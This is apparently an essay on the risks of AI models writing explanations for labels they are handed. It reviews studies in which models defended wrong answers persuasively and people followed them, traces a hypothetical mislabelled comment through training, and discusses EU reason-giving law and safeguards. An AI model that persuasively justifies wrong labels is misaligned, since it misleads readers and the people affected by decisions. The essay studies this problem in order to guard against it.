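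Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, came very close to testing label-conditioned explanations. They asked GPT-4o why a particular wrong answer was correct, then showed its text to some of their 308 participants. Few people could answer the questions unaided. Participants followed the AI more when they saw an explanation, whether its answer was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 21.8% of the time if they saw only its answer, and 17.2% if they also saw the explanation. When it was right, the explanation raised agreement with its answer from 67.2% to 78.2%.

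The results from Palod and colleagues are less clear. People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers with V3's arguments, only slightly more than the 54.2% they accepted with no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that such arguments increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was lower with the arguments (43.9%) than without an explanation (47.3%), because the arguments also led people to accept many more right answers.

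Experience with a bad adviser doesn't necessarily teach people to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with language models that had been told to defend an assigned answer. A model that was wrong every time still persuaded people 48% of the time if they never learned the correct answers, and 21% of the time if they learned them after each conversation. A 50-word explanation may well persuade less, because it can't respond to doubts as a model in a conversation can. But people who read a dataset or a moderation notice seldom find out whether the label was right.

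### The path of one mislabelled comment

An invented comment about the cycle lane can show how an error might spread, though the experiments above bear on only some of the steps. Suppose a resident writes, "About time. Maybe my daughter will get to school without being squashed by a bus." She wants the lane, but the annotators take "About time" for sarcasm and label the comment "against".

The explainer model receives the comment and the label and writes, "'About time' is sarcastic, and the exaggerated image of a child 'squashed by a bus' mocks the safety argument for the lane." Every quoted word is in the comment, so the explanation would pass a check for invented evidence.

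Next, a reviewer rates the explanation. At first she reads the comment as sincere, but the explanation makes sarcasm seem possible, so she gives the explanation 4 out of 5 for plausibility. The form has no question about whether the label is right. The team later reports a high average rating as a sign that the dataset is good.

A student model then trains on the comment, its label and the explanation. One bad item among thousands would make little difference, but annotators who misread one worried parent have probably misread others, and the explainer may defend the wrong label in a similar way each time. The student could learn to treat fear for a child's safety as a sign of mockery.

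In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure in a classifier that used ChatGPT's explanations of social media posts. In some explanations, ChatGPT treated people who were looking for evidence as supporters of a false rumour, and the classifier then classified the rumour as true.

The council then uses the student model to count opinions on a second cycle lane. Another parent writes, "Finally, my son won't have to share the road with lorries." The student labels this "against" and explains that "Finally" is sarcastic. If the parent asks why the council counted him as an opponent, he receives that explanation. He would assume that it gives the reason for the decision, and he might waste his appeal arguing about his tone. The explanation doesn't mention that the student learned from misread comments,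 which would be more useful for him to know.

Correcting the original label would not be enough to repair this. The team would also have to replace the explanation and retrain the student.

### Does a stronger explainer make this worse?

A stronger explainer could make errors harder to spot, because it would make fewer of the logical slips that can warn readers an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues collected for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One of the three said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. Danry and colleagues similarly found that explanations persuaded people less when they didn't logically support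 the verdict.

A text can also be more persuasive without being better reasoned. Yang and colleagues had six people rate explanations by ChatGPT and by human experts for 10 claims from a rumour dataset. ChatGPT scored higher for persuasiveness (4.12 compared with 3.67 out of 5) but almost the same for soundness (3.67 and 3.63). Ten claims are too few for a general conclusion, and Yang and colleagues report no significance test and don't say whether the raters knew who wrote each explanation. ChatGPT's explanations were also less concise, and the extra detail may have impressed the raters.

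Readers can rate a text as highly persuasive without changing their minds. Wang and colleagues' raters found GPT-3's defences of hateful tweets more persuasive when the model reasoned step by step (2.79 compared with 2.33), but these longer defences changed the raters' views of the tweets less than the shorter ones did.

That result is also the best evidence here that more reasoning could help. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-3's explanations of the wrong label moved the average ratings by only 0.09 and 0.15 points, neither a statistically significant change. Its explanations of the right label moved them by 0.43 and 0.47 points in the right direction. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted arguments for the wrong label and that readers found them unsound. Current models write much better and might defend a wrong label smoothly, though Jones and colleagues also saw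 their models struggle to defend some wrong answers coherently.

A stronger explainer is probably also more likely to notice a bad label. This helps only if the prompt lets it object and the team reads the objections. If the prompt asks only for a reason, the explainer uses its extra ability to defend the label. None of these experiments had a stronger and a weaker explainer defend the same wrong labels, so they don't show which effect is larger. A sensible guess is that a stronger explainer helps a team that is looking for errors and makes things worse for a reader who sees only the finished text.

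### When the law requires reasons

The law requires an explanation for some decisions. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosting services in general since 17 February 2024, a service that restricts content as illegal or as a breach of its terms must give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and circumstances the service relied on, any use of automated means, and the legal or contractual ground, with an explanation of why the content falls under it.

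Another model could help write that last explanation afterwards. If a post contains a slur that the terms forbid, a sentence quoting the slur and the rule is informative whoever drafted it, provided the service checks it and takes responsibility for it. But a model that receives only the post and the label has no record of whether a user's complaint or a classifier led to the removal, or of which facts the moderator relied on. If the moderator objected to one phrase and the model cites another, the statement misreports the decision, even if both phrases break the rules.

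Article 86 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with how a decision was made. It covers certain decisions that are based on a high-risk AI system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The article could therefore apply to a classifier that screens job applications, but it usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary propaganda classifier.

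A model could turn a record of such a decision into plain language. If it is given only an application and the label "rejected", it can describe weaknesses in the application, but it has no information about whether they affected the decision or what role the AI system played. An employer therefore needs to record the AI system's output and the human decision-maker's reasons when the decision is made.

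An amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new application date for the stand-alone high-risk systems that Article 86 refers to. The original date was 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main rules for these systems, so it is less clear whether its own date has moved, but the article may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

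### What can protect readers

The simplest safeguard is an accurate caption, such as "An AI model wrote this explanation after being told the label. It was not told why the annotators chose that label." Disclosing that an AI wrote the explanation is unlikely to be enough. Danry and colleagues labeled their texts "AI Explanation", and people still believed them. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people trusted language models more than human advisers (83% compared with 65%). Neither study tested the caption's second sentence, which tells readers more about what the explanation can't show.

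Readers also need something to check the explanation against. Kim and colleagues found that when the AI's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 31.8% of the time if they saw links to sources but no explanation, and 21.8% if they saw neither. For a gold label, the nearest equivalent to those sources would be the annotators' votes and the words they marked. A two-to-one vote would show readers that the label is disputable.

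Another safeguard is to also show the case for the other label. In Wang and colleagues' study, raters who saw explanations for both labels gave nearly the same average ratings as people who saw none. They still misjudged some tweets, though fewer when the explanations were step by step. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read arguments on both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, but with only 25 people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

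Showing both sides has a drawback when the label is right. In Palta and colleagues' study, it reduced the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.77 to 0.97 points on social questions and from 1.94 to 1.46 on everyday ones. But the gap was only about 1.0 on both kinds of question when people saw just the supporting arguments, so adding the opposing argument did no further harm. The texts should also be short. Wang and colleagues' paired step-by-step explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters didn't scroll far enough to read them in full.

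These measures help readers judge a label, but a dataset team can also look for wrong labels before anyone reads the explanations. It can have fresh annotators label a random sample without seeing the gold labels or the explanations, since reading an explanation might lead them to accept a wrong label. If they find 15 wrong labels among 300 items, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, so a dataset of 27,000 items would contain roughly 700 to 2,000 wrong labels. Publishing that rate would give readers at least some of the feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed.

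A random sample measures the error rate but finds few of the errors. To find more, the team can have a model label every item without seeing the gold label, then check the disagreements by hand. A similar method, EVADE (Zuo and colleagues), flags a gold label for possible correction if models give its explanations low scores. A person should make the final decision, because persuasive writing can mislead a model checking labels as well as human readers.
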